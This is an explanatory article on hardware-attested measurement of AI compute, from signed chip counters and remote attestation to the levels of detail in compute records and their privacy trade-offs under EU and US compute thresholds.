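# Hardware-attested measurement of AI compute use: what can be measured and how it can be verified privately

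## What it means for hardware to attest to compute use

Hardware-attested measurement of AI compute use is a proposed method for checking how much computation an AI developer has done, and what kind. The chips that do the work, or devices attached to them, would record their own activity and sign the records with secret keys that the owner cannot read. A regulator, an auditor or a rival government could then check the signatures instead of taking the developer's word. Some data-centre chips on sale today can already sign a statement of which firmware (the low-level software built into a device) they are running, but a signed and trustworthy count of the arithmetic a chip has done is still a research goal.

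The proposal responds to a gap in existing rules. Some laws impose duties based on the amount of computation used. The European Union's AI Act, for example, adds obligations for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the European, American and British approaches and found that all of them relied on figures the companies report themselves. None had an independent technical means of confirming that a reported figure is accurate, or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. The companies probably have good figures, but outsiders cannot check them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) considers it likely that frontier developers track their compute meticulously, because they need to manage costs and reserve hardware months ahead.

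### Chips, operations and runs

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used in AI. The most common kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), such as Nvidia's H100. The arithmetic is mostly multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point format, a computer's version of scientific notation. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second.

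FLOPs are not a uniform unit, because accelerators work with numbers of 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits. Developers often mix these within one training run, giving up precision for speed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that an 8-bit operation makes different demands on the hardware from a 64-bit one, and that a plain count hides the difference. Any rule written in FLOP must therefore specify which operations count and how.

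Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data, so they rarely reach their top speed. Utilisation is the number of operations a chip performs as a share of the most it could perform in the same time. The total for a run follows by multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of running time

A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, runs for 90 days. At 40% utilisation it performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the European threshold. At 12% it performs about 9.3 × 10^24 and stays under the threshold. The developer knows the utilisation, but an inspector who only counted the chips and noted the dates could not distinguish the two cases.

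Most of this computation goes into training or inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does better on its training data. Inference is running a finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. Hyperparameters are the settings developers choose for a training run, such as the number of layers in the model, the size of each adjustment and the quantity of data processed at a time. A competitor could learn a good deal from them about how a model was built.

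### Prover and verifier

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose compute use is being checked. It may be a developer, a data-centre operator or, under a treaty, a government that is responsible for the companies on its territory. The verifier does the checking and may be a public body or a third party.

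The verifier wants evidence that would hold up against a dishonest prover. For international agreements, Baker and colleagues say the evidence should work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. Such evidence would help catch violators and also give other governments a reason to comply. A government that cannot see whether its rivals respect a limit has little reason to respect it, since it could fall behind if it alone holds back.

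An honest prover also wants credible evidence, because it gains nothing from compliance that nobody believes. But it needs to keep its model weights, algorithms and user data secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a monitoring system that leaks secrets could defeat its own purpose. Developers could use it to learn of a rival's breakthrough and copy it, and the mere fear of leaks might push them to move faster. The paper cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. A meter that discloses only total hours or operations is far less intrusive, but its designers will have to show that it discloses nothing more.

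### Remote attestation, step by step

In remote attestation, a device gives a distant party evidence about its own state or activity. This depends on digital signatures. The device holds a private key and a mathematically linked public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, but anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

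Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that develops technical conventions for the internet. For a chip that reports on its compute use, the steps would be these:

1. The device creates a key pair, preferably inside itself, so that the private key never exists anywhere else. A factory that generates the key outside the chip and copies it in has to protect every place the key passes through.
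2. The maker signs a certificate for the public key. The certificate vouches that the matching private key sits inside a genuine device.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The device takes its measurements. These may be fingerprints of its firmware, the reading of a meter, or both.
5. The device signs the measurements and the nonce together and returns them.
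6. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to a maker it has decided to trust, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

The nonce stops a prover from presenting an old report as new, because the signature must cover a random number that had not been generated when the old report was signed.

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already attest to their firmware, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of those chips, describes the process in detail. Each GPU has an identity key fused into the hardware. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. A verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root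 certificate, using its own stored copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the software that supplies the chain. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. The report holds 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a piece of firmware or configuration, and the verifier compares them with Nvidia's list of permitted values. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI workloads confidentially, uses the same exchange and starts it with a nonce (a number used only once).

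Those 64 records identify the device and its software. None of them shows how much work the device has done, so an attested compute meter would have to add its reading to the message.

When a device starts, permanent code in the hardware measures the next program before launching it, that program measures the one after, and so on. Nothing measures the first link, the root of trust, which is the small part of the chip that holds the secret key. All other security claims depend on it. Birkholz and colleagues use the term for components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. In practice, the verifier accepts the root of trust on the maker's word. Anyone who extracted its key could forge reports that pass every later check.

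### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a private key that the maker certified signed this exact message after the verifier sent its nonce. If the key has never left its chip, the message came from that chip.

Hardware attestation establishes identity much better than the methods inspectors have now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server builder Super Micro. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. A replica with no certified key inside cannot sign a fresh random number, even if its labels and stickers are convincing.

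The signature does not show that the number in the message is right. A module that signs whatever a meter passes to it will also sign wrong readings. O'Gara and colleagues make the general point that a corrupted input yields an untrustworthy output even when the module processes it correctly. AI chips contain operation counters, but engineers added them for debugging and users can reset them. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026), tamper-resistant paths for reading such counters and attested firmware for monitoring them do not yet exist. With both in place, a verifier that had inspected the metering software could use its hash to confirm that the chip was running it. The verifier would still have to rely on the maker's assurance about the underlying circuits.

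The nonce dates the signature, not the reading. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may generate a value long before signing it, for instance at start-up while it waits for a network connection, and they leave it to the signer to make sure the value is still current. This delay matters a great deal for a claim about what a chip was doing at a particular hour, but little for a running total, which the next report will bring up to date.

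A signature also covers only the device that made it. If a developer operates 10,000 chips but submits reports from only 6,000, all 6,000 signatures will be valid even though the total leaves out the other 4,000 chips. No cryptographic check on the submitted reports will reveal the omission. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want the verifier to know which devices made up a training cluster, since otherwise a developer could report selectively.

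Trust in attestation also depends on who made the chip and who has it. A domestic regulator may be content to rely on Nvidia's certificate, but a rival state has more reason to hesitate. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification built into chips. The prover also usually has the hardware in its own building, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the physical protection of present devices was not meant for an untrusted operator working without inspection. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing, so interference may be possible but should leave traces. That seems more attainable, but somebody has to look for the traces, which brings back some of the visits that remote attestation might have saved.

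### Protected environments and commitments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor where the machine's operator cannot read the code and data or alter them unnoticed. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them, so the protection is meant to hold even if the operating system is compromised. Running work inside TEEs is called confidential computing, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the protected area includes the main processor, the GPUs and the links between them. To measure compute use, code inside a TEE can read a meter and sign the result out of the operator's reach. A full TEE may not be necessary, however, as O'Gara and colleagues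 suggest that secure meters plus a small separate module for cryptography could be enough. Such a module has fewer functions than a TEE, and so fewer potential flaws, and it might avoid the delay that a TEE's extra encryption can cause in AI workloads.

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file or record without revealing it. It is usually made with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and finding a second file that gives it is infeasible in practice. A developer can hand over the fingerprint of its training code on the day a run begins without sharing the code. An auditor who later sees the code can recompute the fingerprint, and a match shows that the code has not changed. If a record is short or guessable, such as a single hyperparameter, a verifier could try every plausible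 value until one matched. To prevent this, the prover first mixes in a secret random number, which it discloses only when it reveals the record. A commitment does not show that its contents are true or acceptable. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for hardware security, similarly says that software hashes become meaningful only once they are tied to something real, such as an audit.

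### Origin of the proposal

The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, which looked for ways to make AI developers' claims checkable, covers the main ingredients. Among other things, it recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI accelerators. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) were then available on general-purpose processors, while AI work was moving to specialised chips that lacked them. The report also described remote attestation, including its use to show that a computation took a certain amount of time.

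A separate recommendation, on "high-precision compute measurement", asked one or more AI laboratories to account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project and to report whether others could adopt the method. Brundage and colleagues thought such figures could help outside oversight, since an auditor who noticed that an organisation had more computing power than it reported using on a project might uncover undisclosed work. They were cautious, however, because such accounting has costs and nobody knew how far it could be standardised, and they did not call for a general requirement. They wanted developers to keep better records themselves, perhaps with automatic logging, and their discussion of measurement does not mention a signed meter.

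O'Gara and colleagues combined the two lines of work in a paper that came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. They propose that AI chips produce verifiable certificates of facts about their own operation, such as the size of a workload or the number of hours a device has been active. They divide the properties worth certifying into three groups with different technical requirements. Compute accounting measures how much computation took place, so that a verifier can compare it with declared uses. Workload classification distinguishes AI work from other work, and training from later stages of a model's life. Detailed workload verification confirms particular facts about a run, such as that its training data contained no weapons-related material, without disclosing the data or the code.

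## Choosing the level of detail, from accelerator hours to hyperparameters

A signed record of AI compute use can contain as little as the number of hours a chip was active, or as much as the settings and data of a training run. More detail lets a verifier check compliance with more kinds of rules, but it also reveals more about the prover's business and takes more engineering to produce reliably. The table lists six levels of detail, from coarsest to finest.

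| Level | What the record contains | Question it can answer | What it leaves open | What it reveals about the prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator time | Which chips were active and for how long | Could the prover have exceeded a given amount of computation? | How hard the chips worked, and on what | Number of chips, busy periods, rough spending |
| Operations performed | Count of arithmetic operations, ideally for each number format | How much computation did the chips do? | Whether the work served one model or many, and whether it was training | Efficiency of the prover's software, use of low-precision arithmetic |
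| Chips that worked together | Which chips exchanged data, when and how much | Could this have been one large run? | Whether the connected chips really trained the same model | Cluster size and network layout, perhaps how the developer divides a model among chips |
| Kind of workload | A label such as "training" or "inference" | Does the rule cover this work? | Which model it was, and whether the label is right | How the prover divides its chips between research and customers |
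| Identity of the code | A fingerprint of the program | Did the run use the declared program? | What the program does and what data went into it | When the code changed, and the code itself if a reviewer has to read it |
| Hyperparameters, data and model properties | Model size, amount of data, fingerprints of datasets, test results | Did the run meet detailed conditions? | How the model behaves outside the tests | Much of the recipe, unless the check conceals it |

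O'Gara and colleagues call the first two levels compute accounting, the fourth workload classification, and the last two detailed workload verification. They treat the connections between chips as a separate mechanism, "verifiable cluster configuration", which supports the other classes.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) arranges the data that cloud companies hold about their customers on a similar scale. Billing records list the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use. Cluster data cover power consumption and traffic between servers, and server data cover how busy the chips' cores and memory are. Cloud companies already collect the billing and cluster data, and some also collect the server data. They do not collect code, training data or hyperparameters, and they typically design their services so that the company cannot inspect these.

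### Accelerator time

For example, a developer might have 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. This is the "dense" rate, for ordinary matrices. Nvidia also advertises twice that rate for matrices in which half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern.

At 40% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour:

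989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 3,600 s ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 146 days on the 20,000 chips. The 10^26 figure was the reporting threshold in US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which a later order revoked in January 2025.

Suppose the chips attest only to their 70 million hours. If the verifier knows only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, it can only place the total between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold falls inside that range, so the verifier cannot tell whether the developer crossed it, even if the reported hours are accurate and unforgeable.

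Chip-hours are enough to settle easier cases, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. At 100% utilisation in BF16, 10^26 FLOP would take 28 million chip-hours, or about 58 days on 20,000 chips. A developer with fewer chip-hours cannot have reached the threshold in this format, however good its software. Heim and colleagues call this kind of figure a theoretical compute budget, and note that it limits the size of any single workload, even an unknown one. An empirical budget replaces the assumed utilisation with readings from the hardware.

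Theoretical budgets depend heavily on the assumed peak. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. This implies a peak of about 630 TFLOP/s per chip, but at a peak of 989 TFLOP/s the same chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Two competent verifiers using the same chip-hours and utilisation could therefore reach totals where one is more than 50% higher than the other.

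A rule should also specify whether it counts hours reserved, hours powered on or hours spent computing. A cloud company charges for a reserved chip even when the chip is idle, so billed hours can exceed active ones. This excess is harmless if billed hours serve as an upper limit, but misleading if they serve as an estimate of work done.

Chip-hours are still attractive because measuring them requires little new infrastructure. Ansari rates cloud billing records as deployable now, and describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at code or data. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, nobody combines them across providers, and they miss chips that a developer owns and runs itself. Attested hours from the chips themselves could fill these gaps.

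### What counts as an operation

Counting operations removes the need to guess utilisation, but only if everyone counts in the same way. AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum in a single step, which the usual convention counts as two operations. A meter that counted it as one would report half the total.

An instruction count differs from a count of arithmetic operations because one instruction to a chip's matrix-multiplying parts, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, can trigger hundreds or thousands of multiplications. O'Gara and colleagues therefore list arithmetic operations, total instructions and tensor-core use as separate quantities for a secure meter to measure, along with the volume of data moving through memory and off the chip.

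The number of operations a chip can perform in an hour depends on the number format. An H100's peak is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for BF16. If the developer in the example might have trained in either format, 70 million chip-hours at 20% to 60% utilisation could represent 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a sixfold range. A law could weight operations by format, but the European Commission (2025) chose to count them all equally in the annex on training compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which interpret the AI Act. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits can reach the threshold in half the time on the same chips.

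#### Operations in the hardware and in the model

The guidelines accept two ways to estimate training compute. One is the hardware formula from the previous section. The other ignores the chips and works out how many operations the model's mathematics requires. For many large language models this is approximately:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text that the model processes in training). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for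 every token. A dense model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens would need about 10^26 FLOP.

The two methods can give different answers for the same run, mainly because of recomputation. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. If a developer recalculates all of them, each step contains a second forward pass, and the hardware performs about 8 × P × D operations instead of the 6 × P × D that the model's mathematics requires.

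The European Commission says that developers need not count this recomputation. A simple hardware counter would include it because it cannot distinguish the repeated multiplications from any others. If the 20,000 chips in the example performed 10^26 operations with full recomputation, only about 7.5 × 10^25 would count under the European method. "Utilisation" is also ambiguous, because some engineers calculate it from the model's operations alone. A chip at 40% by the hardware measure would be at 30% by theirs.

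#### Operations that belong to a model

Legal thresholds apply to models, but counters measure activity on chips, so calculating a model's total from counter readings requires deciding which computation to include. Under the European guidelines, developers should include the computation used to generate non-public synthetic data (training material produced by another model), even for samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Evaluations that serve only to diagnose a model do not count, and neither do research experiments that produce only knowledge for the staff. All of these activities could run on the same chip in the same week, and the counter would add them together.

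Some relevant operations may run on someone else's chips. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the example of a developer who queries another company's closed model and often cannot know exactly how much computation the answers took. It recommends making a reasonable estimate in such cases and justifying it in writing. A related problem is that inputs a developer presents as training data may contain the results of earlier computation, which would be missing from the count for the run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes placing a secure processor alongside each AI chip, raises this problem and describes it as likely to be solvable.

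The European rules let developers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For a report of 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could be between 7 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26. In the running example, chip-hours alone would not meet even this loose standard, because the developer would need to know that utilisation was between 28% and 52%, and a range of 20% to 60% is too wide.

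The safest unit for an attested meter is probably the single arithmetic operation. The meter counts each multiplication and each addition the chip performs as one operation, whatever its purpose, and keeps a separate tally for each number format. Lawyers and auditors can then apply their own weights and exclusions to the tallies, and change those rules later without anyone replacing the chips. The raw count will usually be higher than the amount that counts toward a European-style threshold, so a prover that wants a deduction will have to supply more detailed evidence.

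Combined with chip-hours, per-format tallies disclose utilisation, which shows how efficiently the developer's software runs. They also show whether the developer has learned to train in 8-bit arithmetic, which a competitor might like to know. Reporting one total every few months would disclose less than reporting every hour.

### Which chips worked together, and on what

Twenty thousand chips that perform 10^26 operations in total may have trained one very large model, or they may have worked as 20 separate groups of 1,000. In the second case, each group performed only 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold.

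Training a frontier model with present methods requires chips to exchange data at very high speed, so a record of their connections helps to show whether they are working on the same training run. The record could list the identities of the chips in a cluster, when they communicated and how much data they exchanged. Heim and colleagues point out that even the network's layout can rule out a shared parallel workload, since two servers that cannot communicate within a cluster cannot take part in one. But a fast connection does not prove that chips are working together, because chips on the same network may be doing unrelated jobs. O'Gara and colleagues also expect that improvements in decentralised training, which needs less bandwidth between sites, will make the effective size of a cluster harder to establish.

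Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. If a developer trains part of a model with one cloud company and the rest with another, the total at each company may stay below the reporting threshold. The rate at each may still be typical of a reportable run, which would be a reason to compare records.

A map of connections is more sensitive than a total because it shows how large a cluster the developer can operate. Detailed traffic patterns can also indicate how the developer divides a model among chips. For most threshold rules, the verifier needs only the number of chips in each connected group.

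The next level of detail is what the chips were doing. Heim and colleagues distinguish four stages in a model's life: design, when researchers try out ideas; training on a large dataset; enhancement, which refines the trained model; and deployment, when people use it. Labeling each block of computation with its stage would let the verifier split the total by stage. If 60% of the 10^26 operations in the example were inference for customers, at most 4 × 10^25 went into training.

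The label discloses little beyond how the prover divides its resources, though that can be an important secret for a company short of chips. The evidence behind the label reveals more. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a secure processor could infer some properties of a workload from clock cycles, power consumption, the number of accelerators and patterns of memory use, without the developer changing anything. Such inferences can produce both false positives and false negatives. O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether measurements of this kind would be enough, or whether the monitor would have to inspect the chip's memory. Inspecting memory would increase what the monitor could leak, because the memory holds the model and its data.

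Changes to a model's weights in memory would come close to defining training, because a training run has to change the weights and inference does not. Heim and colleagues list detecting these changes as a possible measurement but say that nobody can currently do it.

### The code, settings and data of a run

A hash identifies the exact program that ran, whereas a label gives only its type. If a verifier has reviewed some training code, an attested hash can show that the chips ran that code and no other version. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes this as useful to both sides of a cloud contract. Developers could show which chips trained their model and for how long. Chip owners could show which models were trained on their hardware, as evidence that it had not hosted an unreported run.

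A hash conceals the program's contents, so an observer who sees a series of hashes learns mainly when the code changed. The larger loss of privacy comes at the start, if a reviewer reads the source code. Without that review, the verifier knows only that the same unknown program ran throughout. Even reviewed code may read its settings and data from other files, so the verifier needs hashes of those too.

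The finest records cover the settings, the data and the finished model. A verifier could use some of these to answer the coarser questions too. For example, a dense model's training compute can be calculated as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, without knowing the utilisation, number formats or amount of recomputation. But many developers refuse to publish the size of their models and the quantity of training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that among the makers of recent reasoning models only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute.

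Rules about content do require this level of detail. Executive Order 14110 had specific reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A count of operations cannot show whether a dataset consists of genes or novels. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* explains that a clean dataset is not enough either, because the developer may have trained on a different one. The verifier also needs evidence that the model was trained on the dataset provided.

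The same survey describes a published protocol for making that link, but the prover must give the verifier its training data, weights and code. The protocol also has trouble detecting small additions of harmful data and does not suit training where the data are not fully known in advance. According to the survey, how to verify a model's architecture or training procedure remains an open question. The finest level of detail therefore exposes the most private information and relies on some of the least mature methods.

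Even a complete record of how a developer trained a model does not show whether the model is dangerous. Somebody still has to test the model and decide which results are acceptable, and Baker and colleagues call work on evaluations and standards a necessary complement to verification.

### Recording more than the verifier sees

The device can record in fine detail and disclose only a summary. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the secure processor would hold low-level "receipts" of the computation and convert them, on the device, into the claim the verifier cares about. For the 20,000 chips, that claim might be that no model received more than 10^26 FLOP of training. The number of chips, their utilisation and the model's size could all stay secret.

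This works only if someone can state the claim precisely enough for a program to check. A program could check "fewer than 10^26 operations" once the law has defined an operation, but it may not be able to check "no weapons-related training data", because people disagree about what counts as weapons-related. In such cases, the proposal lets the verifier examine the receipts. To limit disclosure, a representative could read them in a controlled room under the prover's supervision and take away only what they remember. This protects long datasets well, but the representative could still memorise a short fact such as a parameter count.

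The design also requires the verifier to trust the program that writes the summary, because a verifier who receives only "yes" cannot see whether the underlying figures look odd. With the chip-hours and operation counts, the verifier could at least compare them with each other and with the electricity bill.

### Whether totals are enough

The practical case for coarse measurement is that totals disclose little and existing systems can supply some of them. According to Erben and colleagues, one advantage of training compute as a regulatory measure is that third parties such as cloud companies can potentially verify it without proprietary information. Finer options, starting with an attested count of operations, would take longer to put in place.

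Political concerns also favor reporting less detail. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that mechanisms disclose only narrowly specified data, preferably with the hardware owner's knowledge and consent, and apply only to the highest-risk hardware. Governments and armed forces also use AI chips and would object to detailed reporting on their own use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* warns that some ways of verifying workloads could enable far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips. It suggests designing mechanisms to limit a regulator's powers, for example by supporting voluntary proof but not remote monitoring.

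The objection to totals is that permitted and forbidden work can produce the same total. In the running example, the developer could run a secret project on a tenth of the chips for all 146 days and describe the work as customer service. Those 2,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations, enough to reach the European threshold by themselves. The attested total would be correct, so a more accurate meter would not expose the false statement about what the operations were for.

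Tolerances make the problem worse. The European margin of 30% is reasonable for a company estimating its own training compute in good faith. But applied to an account of everything the 20,000 chips did, it would allow 3 × 10^25 operations to go unexplained, three times the European threshold.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to show that a cluster ran no undeclared workloads, which totals cannot do. It proposes capturing, hashing and timestamping all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. If the verifier later asks, the prover must demonstrate that its declared workloads correspond to the recorded traffic. Secret work that communicated with the outside would leave traffic that no declared workload explains. The verifier initially receives only fingerprints, so collecting fine-grained evidence does not require disclosing it immediately.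 The method does not address whether the declared work was permitted or whether the prover has another, secret data centre.

The objection is decisive for an agreement that forbids a particular kind of AI development, especially between states that expect each other to cheat. It has less force for a domestic rule that requires a report above a certain amount of compute, because a low enough total rules out a violation whatever the chips were doing, provided the account includes every chip. Totals also support the finer checks, because a prover would need spare chips to fabricate evidence for a declared run, and a complete account of chip-hours limits how many it has.

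### Finding the coarsest sufficient level

A sensible procedure is to start with the coarsest record, work out what could be true given that record, and ask for more detail only if the developer could be either complying with the rule or violating it. Suppose the rule requires developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counted using the European method.

If the 20,000 chips were active for only four weeks, the verifier needs to know only the accelerator time for that period. Even at 100% utilisation and the 8-bit peak rate, the chips could not have performed more than about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The verifier should still add any earlier computation on the same model to this total.

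After 146 days, accelerator hours are no longer enough, and the verifier needs the operation count. A count below 10^26 shows that the developer stayed under the threshold, unless it also used outside computation that the rule includes. If the count is 1.2 × 10^26, the developer may have crossed the threshold, but the chips may instead have trained several smaller models or spent half their time on inference. If they trained a single model with full recomputation, only 9 × 10^25 of those operations would count.

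At this point the law could presume that the developer has crossed the threshold and let it rebut that presumption with more detailed evidence. A developer that does not mind reporting could accept the presumption and report. One that objects could choose the least sensitive proof, such as the sizes of its connected clusters or the share of its compute used for inference, and would have to prove details of its code only if its argument depended on recomputation. Most developers would never reach that stage, and those that did would know what they were disclosing and why.

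If a rule concerns the nature of the work, the procedure starts further down the table. A ban on training with certain data, or on a certain type of model, applies to small runs as well as large ones, so a low compute total shows compliance only if it is too low for any useful run of the forbidden kind. Negotiators who want such a rule have to either accept evidence about code and data from the outset or rewrite the rule so that a coarser record can show compliance.

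## Metering time and operations on the chip

The debugging counters already in AI chips are not enough to produce a trustworthy count of operations in each number format. Such a count also needs surrounding components that stop the chip's owner from resetting it, changing it before it is signed, or withholding an unfavorable report.

### What a trustworthy meter needs

The counter should be next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, because a log kept by the server's software would cover only the work that passed through that software. An accelerator has many groups of arithmetic circuits running in parallel. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Each group could have its own counter, and a central circuit could add up the counts.

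The counter must also be large enough to hold the total. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a 64-bit counter, which can hold numbers up to about 1.8 × 10^19, would return to zero after about 13 hours. *Technical Options* allots 96 bits to each chip's count, which would be enough for millions of years at that rate.

A monotonic counter can only go up, but it is difficult to keep its value when the power goes off. Flash memory holds its contents without power, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that it is slow to write and wears out, and an operation count changes far too fast to save every change. They suggest copying the count to flash at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails.

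A simpler design leaves out the capacitor and rounds the count up each time the chip starts. If the count is copied hourly, a cautious designer would add an hour's work at peak speed at each start, so that the total is never too low. For an H100 running at 40% utilisation and restarted once a day for 146 days, this would overstate the true total by about 10%. A developer close to a legal threshold would probably prefer to pay for the capacitor.

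The saved value must be stored in memory that only the meter can write to. O'Gara and colleagues think the ordinary storage for a chip's settings nearly meets this requirement, although a meter would rewrite it more often and need it to be more strictly protected.

A chip needs a clock to count its active hours, though not to count operations. Its processing cycles are a poor substitute for a clock because chips speed up and slow down. O'Gara and colleagues describe a real-time clock that corrects itself for temperature and pressure, but they do not settle how to secure it against deliberate interference with its surroundings or power supply. A battery could keep the clock running while the chip is switched off or in transit. The verifier can partly check the reported hours against its own clock, since no chip can have been active for more than 168 hours between two reports a week apart.

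Finally, the link that carries the count to the signing key needs the same protection as the counter and the key.

### One reading, from counter to signed report

Suppose an H100 works in BF16 at 40% utilisation and reports once a week. A meter with all these parts could produce its 42nd report as follows:

1. Before the chip enters service, it creates its key pair, and the verifier records the public key.
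2. During the week, each group of arithmetic circuits adds its operations to its own tally.
3. The central circuit adds these tallies to the running total and saves the result to protected memory every hour.
4. At the end of the week, the verifier sends a nonce.
5. The meter takes a snapshot, so that the figures do not change while the chip prepares the report. The total has risen from 2.000 × 10^21 to 2.239 × 10^21 operations, and the chip has been active for 168 hours.
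6. The signing module combines these figures with the nonce, the firmware's fingerprint, the report number and a hash of report 41, and signs the whole message.
7. The verifier checks the signature and nonce, then subtracts last week's total. The chip performed about 2.39 × 10^20 operations. At peak speed it could have performed 5.98 × 10^20, so its utilisation was 40%.

The report number shows whether a report is missing. If report 42 never arrives, the running total in report 43 will still include that week's operations, so the verifier will know how much work was done but not exactly when.

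A chip that stops reporting altogether is a harder problem, because no later total will include the work it did after its last report. It may have broken down, or its owner may have disconnected the meter. *Technical Options* suggests that each accelerator send frequent scheduled signals that all is well, and that someone investigate any chip that misses one.

### Adapting the counters already on the chip

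The quickest way to build a meter would be to use the chip's existing counters. According to Ansari, an H100 tracks floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and to the server, and power consumption. But the host, the ordinary processor that manages the accelerator, can reset or alter these readings if its software has sufficient privileges.

New firmware could take that control away. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small general-purpose cores, some of which have access to everything on the chip. One of these could read the counters, block resets, keep the running total and have it signed with the attestation key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) found that public documentation suggests the H100 has three features this would require: it checks the signature on its firmware, blocks a return to older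 versions, and has secure memory that survives a loss of power. Petrie wanted these features for a licensing scheme, which existing chips could perhaps support within a year.

This design needs no new chip hardware, and it should slow the chip only slightly because the counters already exist. However, the chip accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, so outsiders could not build the meter without the company's help. They would also find it hard to audit firmware on a proprietary chip. The design depends on both the firmware and the signature check, and physical attacks can defeat that check on devices that lack specific protection against them.

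Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest of the three designs against a determined adversary. Even a weak meter would improve on self-reporting, because a company would have to tamper with its own hardware to understate its compute. Tampering is riskier and harder to explain than reporting a wrong figure.

### Spreading security blocks over the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential piece of the chip's logic and stores an allowance of operations. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

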